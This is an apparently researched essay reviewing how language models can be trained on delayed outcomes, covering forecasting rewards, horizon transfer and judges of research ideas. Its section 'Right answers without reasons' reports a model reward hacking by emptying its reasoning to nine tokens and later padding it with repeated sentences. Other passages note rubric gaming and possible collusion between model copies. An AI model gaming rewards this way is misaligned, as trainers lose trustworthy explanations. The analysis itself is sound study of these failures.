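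The bias shrinks as the deadline approaches, but it returns whenever the trainers add new questions. A system that generates 500 questions a day and trains on those that have resolved will always have too many quick successes among the recent questions it trains on.

### Market prices as a reward

Some questions have a prediction market, where the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens serves as a probability. Trainers could reward a forecast for being close to the price, which is available immediately and much less noisy than the outcome.

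Market prices are usually good forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* compares ten AI systems on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. The best system had a Brier score of 0.147, worse than the 0.134 of the human benchmark, which appears to be the market's own price. Training a model to match such prices could plausibly improve its forecasts, but this comparison doesn't test that.

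The difficulty comes when the market is wrong. Suppose excitement about M has raised its price to 0.40 when its true probability is 0.20. A higher reward is better in this table.

| Forecast | Average reward from the outcome | Reward from the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.40 (same as the market) | −0.20 | 0 |

Scoring forecasts against the market price rewards the model for being as optimistic about new techniques as traders are. If prices are too high for most new techniques, the model will learn to overestimate them too. If prices are too high for some and too low for others, the errors cancel over many questions, and the model can become more accurate than the market.

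Using next month's price instead gives the market time to correct itself. If traders notice M's licence and the price falls to 0.20, the correct forecast earns the best reward. But if excitement grows and the price rises to 0.50, the model learns to predict excitement. Training on a later price is similar to training on the model's own later forecasts, except that traders have money at stake and may know things the model doesn't.

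The trainers would have to hide the current market price from the model, which could otherwise get a high reward by copying it. They would also need a market with enough informed traders, and a question about the defaults of five training libraries is unlikely to attract many.

### Forecasters who predict each other

Without a market, trainers can compare a forecast with those of other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed a way to do this for questions that may never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. They put people with strong forecasting records into two independent groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer the prediction is.

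This can produce honest forecasts because, if you expect the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to research the question yourself. But other results are also stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, only the third result is stable.

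To test the method, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them ten questions, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that resolved in less than a month. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The control group's prizes were random. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

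| Prizes for | People | Error in the main forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

People who tried to match the panel did about as well on the main measure as people who tried to be accurate, and slightly worse on the fuller measure. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time and used similar numbers of sources.

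These results are promising, but the people in the experiment weren't predicting each other's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, points out that this setup is closer to scoring forecasts against a trusted substitute for the answer. The experiment shows that a good panel can stand in for the outcome, but is weaker evidence that two groups predicting each other will report honestly. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates converged, but the true effects of the policies are unknown, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

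Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail, and each looks worse with copies of a language model:

- *Shared bias.* A forecaster who expects the others to be too optimistic about M should be too optimistic as well. Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same biases.
- *Private information.* A forecaster who discovers M's licence should ignore it if the other group won't find it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But rollouts normally run separately, and if five copies out of 50 find the licence, the median hardly moves.
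- *Low effort.* If every copy expects the others to skip the search and answer 0.5, answering 0.5 is the best choice.
- *Collusion.* Organizers can stop people on different teams from talking. Copies of a model may settle on the same answer without communicating.

To reduce these problems, trainers could make the panel a separate forecaster with a good record on resolved questions. But the model would still learn the panel's systematic mistakes, as it would with market prices. If the panel has never seen a technique fail because of its licence, for example, a model that correctly predicts such a failure will lose reward.

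### Grading the reasoning

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging how well a forecaster worked. A separate language model can apply it as soon as the rollout ends. *Belief-State Management*, which does not use the outcome in training, has a rubric with five parts: the search, the handling of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probabilities, and the accuracy of the model's notes.

For each part, the judge scores three criteria from 0 to 2, and the system averages the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, gives a reward of −1. The system divides a long rollout into segments and rewards each one separately, so a good search can earn credit even if the model later reasons badly. This helps with credit assignment, unlike the other early rewards.

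The researchers applied the method to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. They first gave it a tool for condensing its notes, then trained it on example rollouts, and finally trained it on the rubric with either GRPO or PPO, an older policy gradient method. These are the Brier scores.

| Version | Polymarket, 126 questions | ForecastBench, 229 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
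| With the note-taking tool | 0.193 | Not reported |
| After training on examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the rubric training. The further gain of 0.015 with PPO could be due to chance, since there were only 126 questions. The gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is less likely to be due to chance and is the best evidence that the rubric helped.

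Another result from the same work makes this puzzling. The researchers checked 150 rollouts by leading models on 30 live questions and marked those with errors such as overstating the evidence. Rollouts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the marked errors may instead have little effect on accuracy, in which case removing them wouldn't improve forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether the errors affect accuracy.

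They also prove that grading each segment reduces noise without changing the average update, if the grade is *calibrated*. A grade is calibrated if it equals the average final reward the rollout would go on to earn, given everything so far. This condition is demanding, much like surrogacy, and there is no particular reason to expect a rubric about good research habits to meet it.

Suppose one rollout on M cites nine official sources, weighs several scenarios and ends at 0.60. Another ends at 0.20 because few techniques like M ever become defaults. If the correct probability is 0.20, a judge that rewards thorough research will score the worse forecast higher. The model then learns to write impressive analyses, as Requiem did in Arun's fictional example.

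Trainers can use outcomes to choose the rubric. UniPat AI says it does something like this with its forecasting system, Echo. According to ohsem.me, the training criteria cover the structure of the reasoning as well as agreement with outcomes, and a process called Automated Rubric Search finds the patterns to reward. Machine Heart's *Echo* reports that the resulting model, EchoZ-1.0, beat leading language models and human traders on a forecasting leaderboard. The leaderboard is part of Echo, so the company is reporting results from its own test.

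*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a rubric based on the outcome. GPT-5.4 writes the criteria for each topic from papers that appeared after the forecast date, and a judge compares the model's prediction with five of those papers. The grades therefore reflect what happened, but trainers have to wait for the papers or use forecast dates far enough in the past that the papers already exist.

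A rubric chosen for its fit with past outcomes is itself a surrogate, so it needs comparability, meaning that its scores must relate to outcomes on new questions as they did on the old ones. Habits that help with next week's news, such as finding the latest official statement, may help little with a question about next year. If trainers search through many possible rubrics, the one they select probably also fits its test questions partly by luck. They can check it on new one-week questions within a week, but checking it on new twelve-month questions takes a year.

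## Does skill learned on short questions carry over to long ones?

A lab could train a model without early rewards if training on questions that resolve in days or weeks also made the model better at twelve-month questions. Most published training runs use short questions, so anyone who asks one of those models about method M is relying on the skill carrying over.

### What a long forecast needs

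Some skills should help at any horizon, such as reading the question closely, giving weak evidence little weight and avoiding overconfidence. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice improved calibration even on general knowledge questions, which have no horizon.

Knowing how often things happen carries over less reliably. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within the next three months. These almost always resolve no, because such institutions work slowly. A model trained on them could learn that announced plans are rarely carried out, or that they take longer than three months. Both lessons lead to the same forecasts and rewards in training, but the first could lead to badly wrong forecasts on twelve-month questions.

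Small errors also compound. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

Suppose a library has a 1% chance each week of making M its default, and the model's estimate is 2%. The last column gives the number of independent questions needed to detect an error, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Question | True chance | Model's forecast | Average cost in Brier score | Questions needed |
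|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one week | 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 1,584 |
| Within 52 weeks | 41% | 65% | 0.059 | 65 |

The error barely affects the score on a weekly question, so training on weekly questions corrects it very slowly, but it is a serious mistake on a yearly question. A lab could still collect 1,584 weekly outcomes long before 65 yearly ones, and the weekly outcomes would be enough if the weekly chance is constant.

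In most weeks nothing important changes, so a model can score well on weekly questions by predicting that things will stay as they are. Over a year, a better technique may replace the current one, or two software libraries may merge. Weekly outcomes include few such changes, so they give a model little practice at predicting them.

### Human forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Evidence about people is scarce because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, or the data needed to check them no longer exists, as Open Philanthropy points out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores probability forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasts had horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last questions resolved in 2022.

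Each group judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. These are the average Brier scores. The "base rate" forecaster gives every case a probability equal to how often the event actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: all forecasters | Borders: base rate |
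|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' errors grew with the horizon, partly because more changes in 25 years than in 5. Comparing their errors with the base rate's adjusts for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about 12% lower at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else at any horizon. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

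A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. On questions about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists did so 97% of the time and others 89%. On questions about borders five years ahead, forecasters did so 86% of the time. Their results therefore depended more on the subject than on how far ahead they were forecasting.

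The forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but usually by too little. When someone gave an event at least a 10% chance in five years, their forecasts for longer periods tended to fall below what the compounding formula implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every "yes" on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against broad conclusions.

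The nuclear specialists forecast better than the others at both 5 and 25 years, so the same knowledge seems to help at both horizons. But they gained it from careers spent studying the subject, and the study didn't test whether practice on short questions, with a score after each one, would have improved 25-year forecasts.

Comparing different questions can also hide the effect of the horizon. The pseudonymous writer niplav analyzed forecasts from two public sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found almost no correlation between how long a question lasted and how accurate its forecasts were. On any one question, though, forecasts generally improved as resolution approached. People may choose more predictable subjects for long questions.

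### Language models at different horizons

ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is well suited to this comparison because many of its questions ask for the future value of a data series at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, and roughly 3, 5 and 10 years.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model. By mid-2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

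The comparison between superforecasters and models is indirect. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that the superforecasters answered only once, in mid-2024, and that the models have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

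The institute's announcement doesn't break down results by horizon, and the rankings of new systems depend heavily on short questions. A system typically enters the preliminary ranking about 10 days after submission, when only its 7-day forecasts can have resolved. It enters the main ranking after 50 days, when its first 30-day forecasts have resolved but its 90-day ones haven't. Three-year forecasts made in mid-2024 won't resolve until mid-2027. A new system's rank is therefore almost no evidence of how well it answers twelve-month questions.

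Forecast-Dojo covers shorter periods, with test events lasting at most three months. Ye and colleagues divided each event's lifetime into thirds. The average Brier score of twelve models with research tools improved from 0.670 in the first third to 0.606 in the last. Without tools, the score stayed flat, so new evidence probably explains the improvement.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with prediction markets. Some models beat the market when resolution was further away, but the market was more accurate in the final hours because traders reacted faster to news.

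This doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially good at long forecasts, because markets may be worse at them. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) simulated markets in which traders had the same amount of information at every horizon. Prices were less accurate when the bets paid out in two years instead of four days. Paying interest on the bets removed about 83% of the difference, which suggests that traders were reluctant to tie up their money.

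### What the training studies show

Training studies rarely report their gains by forecast horizon. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues report overall gains on each test set. Chandak and colleagues split OpenForecaster's results by the month in which questions resolved. This shows how the model's performance changes as events get further from its training data, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the model can forecast.

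Ye and colleagues did split the results by horizon for one AlphaBet comparison, described earlier, between training on several forecast dates per event and training on one.

| Time before resolution | Improvement in Brier score from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3–7 days | 0.035 |
| 7–14 days | 0.051 |
| Over 14 days | 0.072 |

Both models practiced on early, middle and late dates, so the comparison doesn't test transfer from short questions. It also doesn't show how much either model improved over the untrained model at each horizon. No published study appears to have trained a model on short questions and measured its improvement on year-long ones.

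Skill learned on short tasks can fail to carry over to long ones, according to an experiment that tested longer tasks rather than longer waits. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on short workflows until it completed all 20 test tasks. It then completed only 5 of 20 workflows that were twice as long, and none of 20 that were four times as long. The same model completed 17 of 20 when trained on the longest workflows, so it was capable of the long tasks but hadn't learned to do them from short ones.

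### Teaching agents to act on delayed consequences

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulation in which a model buys stock for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 simulated days. Each morning the model reads the business records and its own notes, then places orders. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce the restaurant's orders by two thirds. The model can prevent this by buying emergency supplies at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

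The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each under three conditions. Customers don't react to short deliveries in the first condition but do in the second. The third keeps those reactions, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21.

Only 3 of 16 leading models made more profit on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Models often failed to act on problems they had noticed. In 69 of 323 runs with customers who reacted, the models linked falling orders to their own short deliveries, but they protected every customer within three days of writing this down in only 12 of those 69 runs.

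To train the open model Qwen3.8-27B, Bansal and colleagues restored saved runs at a point between day 60 and day 85. The model continued each run four times to the end of the quarter, and a continuation earned a reward if it made more profit than the original run. All four continuations had the same history and later random events, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions. Training used only 64 continuations.

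They then tested the model for 12 full quarters on a business they had kept out of training, with the same instructions before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Times per quarter the model withdrew customers' protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognized the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |

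The $1,489 profit gain is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The model recognized problems about as often as before but protected customers more consistently.

This is also a modest test of transfer from short tasks to long ones, because the model practiced only on the last 5 to 30 days of the quarter and was tested on all 90. The habit of protecting customers seems to have carried over, but good stocking didn't. The model kept too little in reserve from early in the quarter and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency supplies, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Bansal and colleagues think an instruction that limited stock contributed to this.

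A small change in delivery times also affected which supplier the trained model chose. The model moved orders away from the failing supplier on the business used to refine the instructions, where a backup supplier delivered within a day. On the test business, where reliable backups took two days, it bought more from the failing supplier.

The delays in this study exist only inside the simulation. A quarter ends as soon as the model has worked through its 90 mornings, so the reward arrives before the model has changed, and the simulator's rules stay the same from one run to the next. Neither is true when the wait is a real year. The study is useful evidence about credit assignment over a long chain of actions, such as a year-long research project, but it can't show how well a model learns from a forecast that takes a year to resolve. Researchers also can't restart a real project from day 60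 to see what a different decision would have done.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this directly by asking the same question at several horizons, as ForecastBench does. For example, they could ask how likely a new technique is to be the default in at least one library after one month and after twelve. They would train one copy of a model on the one-month versions and a second on an equal number of twelve-month versions, and leave a third untrained. They would then test all three on new twelve-month questions that start after the training questions have resolved.

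Here are three invented sets of Brier scores on that test.

| Untrained | Trained on one-month questions | Trained on twelve-month questions | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Short questions are enough |
| 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | About a third of the gain carries over |
| 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Short questions teach habits that do harm on long ones |

The trainers should also ask the model trained on short questions for a separate probability for each month, then combine these into a twelve-month forecast. If this works much better than asking for the twelve-month forecast directly, the model estimates the monthly rates well but compounds them badly, which is easy to fix. If both methods do badly, the model probably has not learned how things change over a year.

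Turtel and colleagues got a margin of ±0.01 with 965 questions when they compared scoring rules, so about a thousand independent test questions would probably be enough to tell 0.19 from 0.21. But twelve-month questions from a single year aren't independent, and repeating the test over many separate years would require a date-limited model such as the 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct. That model is weak, so if skill failed to carry over in it, skill might still carry over in a stronger one.

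## Can late outcomes teach research judgment?

Suppose a small lab has to choose, on the day method M comes out, whether to spend six months on M or on a rival method, N. A forecaster only has to estimate how likely M is to become a default in three libraries, whereas the lab has to compare what it would achieve with each method, and it will see only one of those results.

### Why a choice is harder to grade than a forecast

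If *U* measures how well a project turns out, the advantage of choosing M is

$$E[U \mid \text{work on M}] - E[U \mid \text{work on N}]$$

A lab that picks M gets one observation of the first term and none of the second. The unseen result is called the *counterfactual*. Asking for two forecasts instead ("Would a project on M succeed?" and "Would a project on N succeed?") doesn't help, because only the question about the chosen project resolves.

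Unlike most forecasts, the choice of what to work on also changes the outcome. A lab that spends six months on M might write a fast implementation, and the third library might switch to M because of it.

Luck can hide a good choice even when both results are known. Suppose a project on M has a 30% chance of success and a project on N has a 20% chance. If the lab could somehow run each project once, the possible results would be:

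| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only M succeeds | 24% |
| Only N succeeds | 14% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 62% |

When exactly one project succeeds, the successful one is the worse choice 37% of the time. The lab would need about 148 projects of each kind, or 148 years of work, to put M two standard errors ahead.

Outcomes also depend on execution. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a mediocre one can succeed because the lab gave it the best engineers. If the lab usually gives its best engineers to techniques like M, its records will make those techniques look better than they are.

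Trainers can't reuse old research decisions the way they reuse old forecasting questions. If a lab worked on one problem last year and a new model would have chosen another, there is no result for scoring the model's choice.

Grading the new model only on decisions where it agrees with the lab could be biased, because labs choose projects for reasons, such as who is available, that often affect whether the project succeeds. The method would be fair if the lab had chosen by coin toss, since the cases of agreement would then be a random sample.

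### Finding cases where both options happened

Researchers have tried to get around the missing counterfactual by looking for pairs of options that people or AI agents have already tried.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) compare published papers by citation count. They started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv and paired papers in the same subject category with similar dates. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

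In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) compare methods tested on the same benchmark. They collected 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks from Papers with Code, a site that ranked methods by their scores. A language model read the paper behind each entry and described the method without giving its results. The final dataset has 11,488 pairs of methods, each labelled with the one that scored higher.

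*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from decisions that AI agents made while working. Two attempts at the same task may go the same way until they split at a point the paper calls a *decision fork*. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the direction the successful attempt took counts as the right answer. A model taking the test is given the task, the work up to the fork and both directions, but nothing that happened afterwards.

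In one example, agents had to repair a language model with a damaged table of word representations. In one attempt, retraining only the table lowered the error measure from about 10.5 to 7.38. In another, multiplying the whole table by different constants got it no lower than 10.15.

Pan and colleagues also found forks inside single runs, where an agent tried one approach, hit an error and then succeeded with another. These are weaker comparisons, because the second approach may have worked thanks to something the agent learned from the failure.

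| | Citation pairs | Leaderboard pairs | Decision forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 720,341 | 11,488 | 502 |
| What was delayed | Citations | Experimental results | The result at the end of an agent's run |
| What both options share | Field and period | Benchmark | Task and earlier work |
| What else differs | Authors, resources, question | Authors, resources, often the year | Later work and luck |

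In each case, the results already exist, so there is no wait. Decision forks come closest to showing what would have happened under a different choice, but there are few of them and the tasks are short. Citations cover years of real research, but two papers from the same field and month can differ in almost everything that affects their success.

Even a decision fork gives only one result for each direction, so the worse direction can win by luck, as with M and N. Pan and colleagues therefore had four language models read the complete record of each candidate fork, and kept the fork only if all four agreed with its label. They also removed forks that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone. Of 4,657 candidates, 502 passed every check.

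Two human reviewers then looked at 100 forks, including 30 that the checks had rejected. When they had a clear preference, they agreed with the label in 170 of 172 judgments. The reviewers had already seen how each attempt ended, so their agreement shows that the labels match the recorded results. It is weaker evidence that the labels reflect good judgment, because a reviewer who knows that a direction failed may find it hard to say whether it was a sensible choice at the time.

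### What training achieved

All three groups ask each question twice, with the options in both orders, and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that always picks the first option scores zero, and one that chooses an option arbitrarily but sticks to it in both orders scores about 50%.

| Training data | Model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Leading untrained model |
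|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation pairs | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Leaderboard pairs | Qwen3, 8 billion | 869 | 20.1% | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |
| Decision forks in software engineering | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 390 | 30.0% | 47.9% | 56.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Tong and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO. The judge read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasoned about them and picked the one it expected to have more citations. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Accuracy kept rising as they added training pairs. The test pairs had larger citation gaps than many of the training pairs, so the judge would probably do worse on papers with similar citation counts.

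Supervised training, in which the model learned to output the right label, gave the best result on leaderboard pairs. It worked far better than asking GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model in general.

Pan and colleagues found that a model trained directly on the labels of their forks memorized the answers. They instead showed a copy of the model the better direction, had it write out its reasoning, and trained the original model to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answer. Accuracy still improved much less on unseen tasks. Counting each order separately, it rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on questions the model had trained on, and from 42.7% to 62.4% on questions from other tasks.

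None of these models learns to give a probability. A lab that used one to compare M and N would get a choice, but no estimate of how much better the chosen one was.

### Right answers without reasons

Mule and colleagues also wanted their model to explain its choices, so they tried reinforcement learning. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could earn up to 1 more point for using the required format, which included a marked space for reasoning.

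After about 23,000 training steps, the responses grew very long and then shrank to nine tokens. The model was filling in the format and giving an answer with no reasoning, and its reward recovered to roughly the earlier level. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the trainers did not intend. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses under 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences and then answered.

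Training the model on a few examples of reasoning first worked better. Mule and colleagues took these explanations from 170 pairs of methods for which a paper discussed why one beat the other. After this training, one version of reinforcement learning produced coherent reasoning and an accuracy of 71.4%. Another version left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as several forecasting runs did. It reached the same accuracy, but its explanations kept getting shorter. They sometimes gave a method's being more recent as the reason it was better, although the descriptions contained no dates.

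The version that stopped reasoning scored 72.7%, slightly more than either of these. It cheated only on the format, since it still had to choose the right method to earn most of its reward. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding correct choices does little to encourage good explanations. A lab deciding whether to trust a recommendation to drop M would want to know the reason for it, but a plausible explanation might have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

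### Quality, popularity or ease of measurement?

Citations measure popularity as well as quality. A paper on M could collect hundreds of citations because every later paper includes a comparison with M, even if nobody uses M. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect and that some important papers receive few at first.

The 30-billion-parameter version of the judge also improved on other measures. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% at picking the paper that reviewers had rated higher at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. At picking the paper with more online attention, it rose from 78.1% to 86.3%, as measured by Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as news and social media.

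The result on reviews is encouraging because reviewers rate a paper before most of its citations arrive. But the test used only papers rated in the top or bottom tenth each year, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge improved almost as much on online attention, so it may have partly learned which papers people will talk about.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge was just recognizing successful authors. They compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same three months and subject category, and separately compared papers on very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across these tests, so fame and fashionable topics can't explain all of the gain.

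A more serious problem is that authors write abstracts after finishing the work and usually include the results. The judge could be learning to recognize projects that went well, but the lab needs it to predict success. Mule and colleagues avoid this by removing results from their descriptions, and they manually checked the descriptions in their test set.

Leaderboards measure something narrower than citations do. They can show that one entry scored higher than another on a set of questions, but not whether the higher score was worth six months of work. They also omit ideas that failed too badly to be published, although avoiding such ideas is an important part of research judgment.

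Newer methods tend to win on leaderboards, so a model can beat chance by always choosing the newer one. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer method won 55% of the pairs, the older one won 21%, and in the other 23% both methods came from the same year. Choosing the newer method, and guessing when the years matched, would score about 67%, which is more than GPT-5 scored. The directly trained model scored 77.1% overall, but only 65.4% on pairs from the same year. The lower figure is a better guide for a lab choosing between two new proposals, since neither is older.

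The labels on decision forks reflect what the task's automatic grader checks. Pan and colleagues introduce good judgment with the example of a programmer whose clean code passes the same tests as hasty code but makes every later change easier. Their labels mostly miss this kind of advantage because the record ends when the task does.

### Later papers and other fields

Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on papers published through 2024, then tested it on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. On 194 pairs of papers published after the original model's release, which that model can't have memorized, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

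However, this isn't quite a forecast made before 2025, because the training labels appear to use citation counts from about December 2025. If late-2024 papers on a topic collected many citations during 2025, the judge could learn that the topic was popular and use that when judging the 2025 papers. A strict split by date would count only citations made before the first test paper appeared. In a fast-moving field, the judge would then have to rely on older citation patterns.

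Judgment also carried over only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a judge on computer science alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. On 160 pairs of papers from biology, a field absent from the training data, the judge trained on all the arXiv fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more pairs judged correctly.

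The leaderboard models had more trouble. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, using papers from 2024 onwards. Their best model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A model that chose arbitrarily but gave the same answer in both orders would score about 50%, so 49.1% is evidence of skill only if the model often changed its answer when the order changed. On the 52 pairs from 2025 alone, one of their models scored 57.7% and GPT-5 scored 48.1%, but a gap of five pairs could easily be due to chance.

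They did better on 1,750 pairs from the earlier paper *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. One of their models scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieved papers. These pairs compare methods across several benchmarks and share no ideas with the training set, so this result is the best evidence that the skill extends beyond the original leaderboards.

Pan and colleagues studied how judgment changes when the evidence arrives later. At each fork, a language model with access to the right answer estimated how much an observer would need to see before the better direction became clear. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 untrained models.

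| What makes the better direction clear | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A decisive fact already visible | 62.3% |
| Hints already visible | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more work | 21.0% |

Giving two of the models more time to reason made no clear difference. The forks in the last row most resemble real research decisions, and they make up 29% of the research forks but only 9% of the engineering ones. Low accuracy on them may also reflect noisy labels, because the longer an attempt continues after a fork, the more likely it is that something else will determine the result.

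The model was trained on engineering decisions and tested on other engineering decisions, so it is unknown whether it would choose better in machine-learning research.

### From judging ideas to choosing projects

A judge is useful for research if acting on its choices leads to better work. Tong and colleagues took a step toward this by using a 4-billion-parameter version of their judge to reward ideas generated by another model. Each time, the model read one of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 and proposed eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared all 28 pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

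GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which ideas would get more citations. The table shows how often an idea from the trained 30-billion-parameter model beat one from the same model before training.

| Judge used as the reward | Papers from January–July 2025 | Papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| After citation training | 81.5% | 83.0% |

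With no improvement, the figure would be 50%, so around two thirds of the gain came from a judge that hadn't trained on citations. Citation training added something, but it may have helped the model write abstracts that language models rate highly. The three voting models judged 84.4% of real pairs of papers correctly, but they may be less accurate on ideas that another model has learned to make attractive. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so there were no late outcomes to check the votes against.

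Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas before anyone runs experiments, but they say they haven't tested enough to know how well this would work.

Pan and colleagues measured what happened when an agent followed advice. For 41 software tasks, they wrote notes about decision points they had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks. Each note described the situation, the direction to take and the one to avoid. A separate agent then attempted the tasks.

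| Advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained model | 33.7% |
| The right direction at every fork | 39.0% |

The trained model picked the right direction at 77 of the 98 forks, and its advice more than doubled the agent's success rate. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that better judgment leads to better results. But Pan and colleagues didn't test advice from the untrained model or advice chosen at random. The notes also included where earlier attempts had gone wrong and an instruction to run tests before finishing, which could have helped even if some of the recommended directions were bad.

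Each run in this trial lasted at most 80 minutes. A lab deciding whether to spend six months on M has no earlier attempts at the same project that would show which decisions will matter, and it may have to come up with the alternatives itself.

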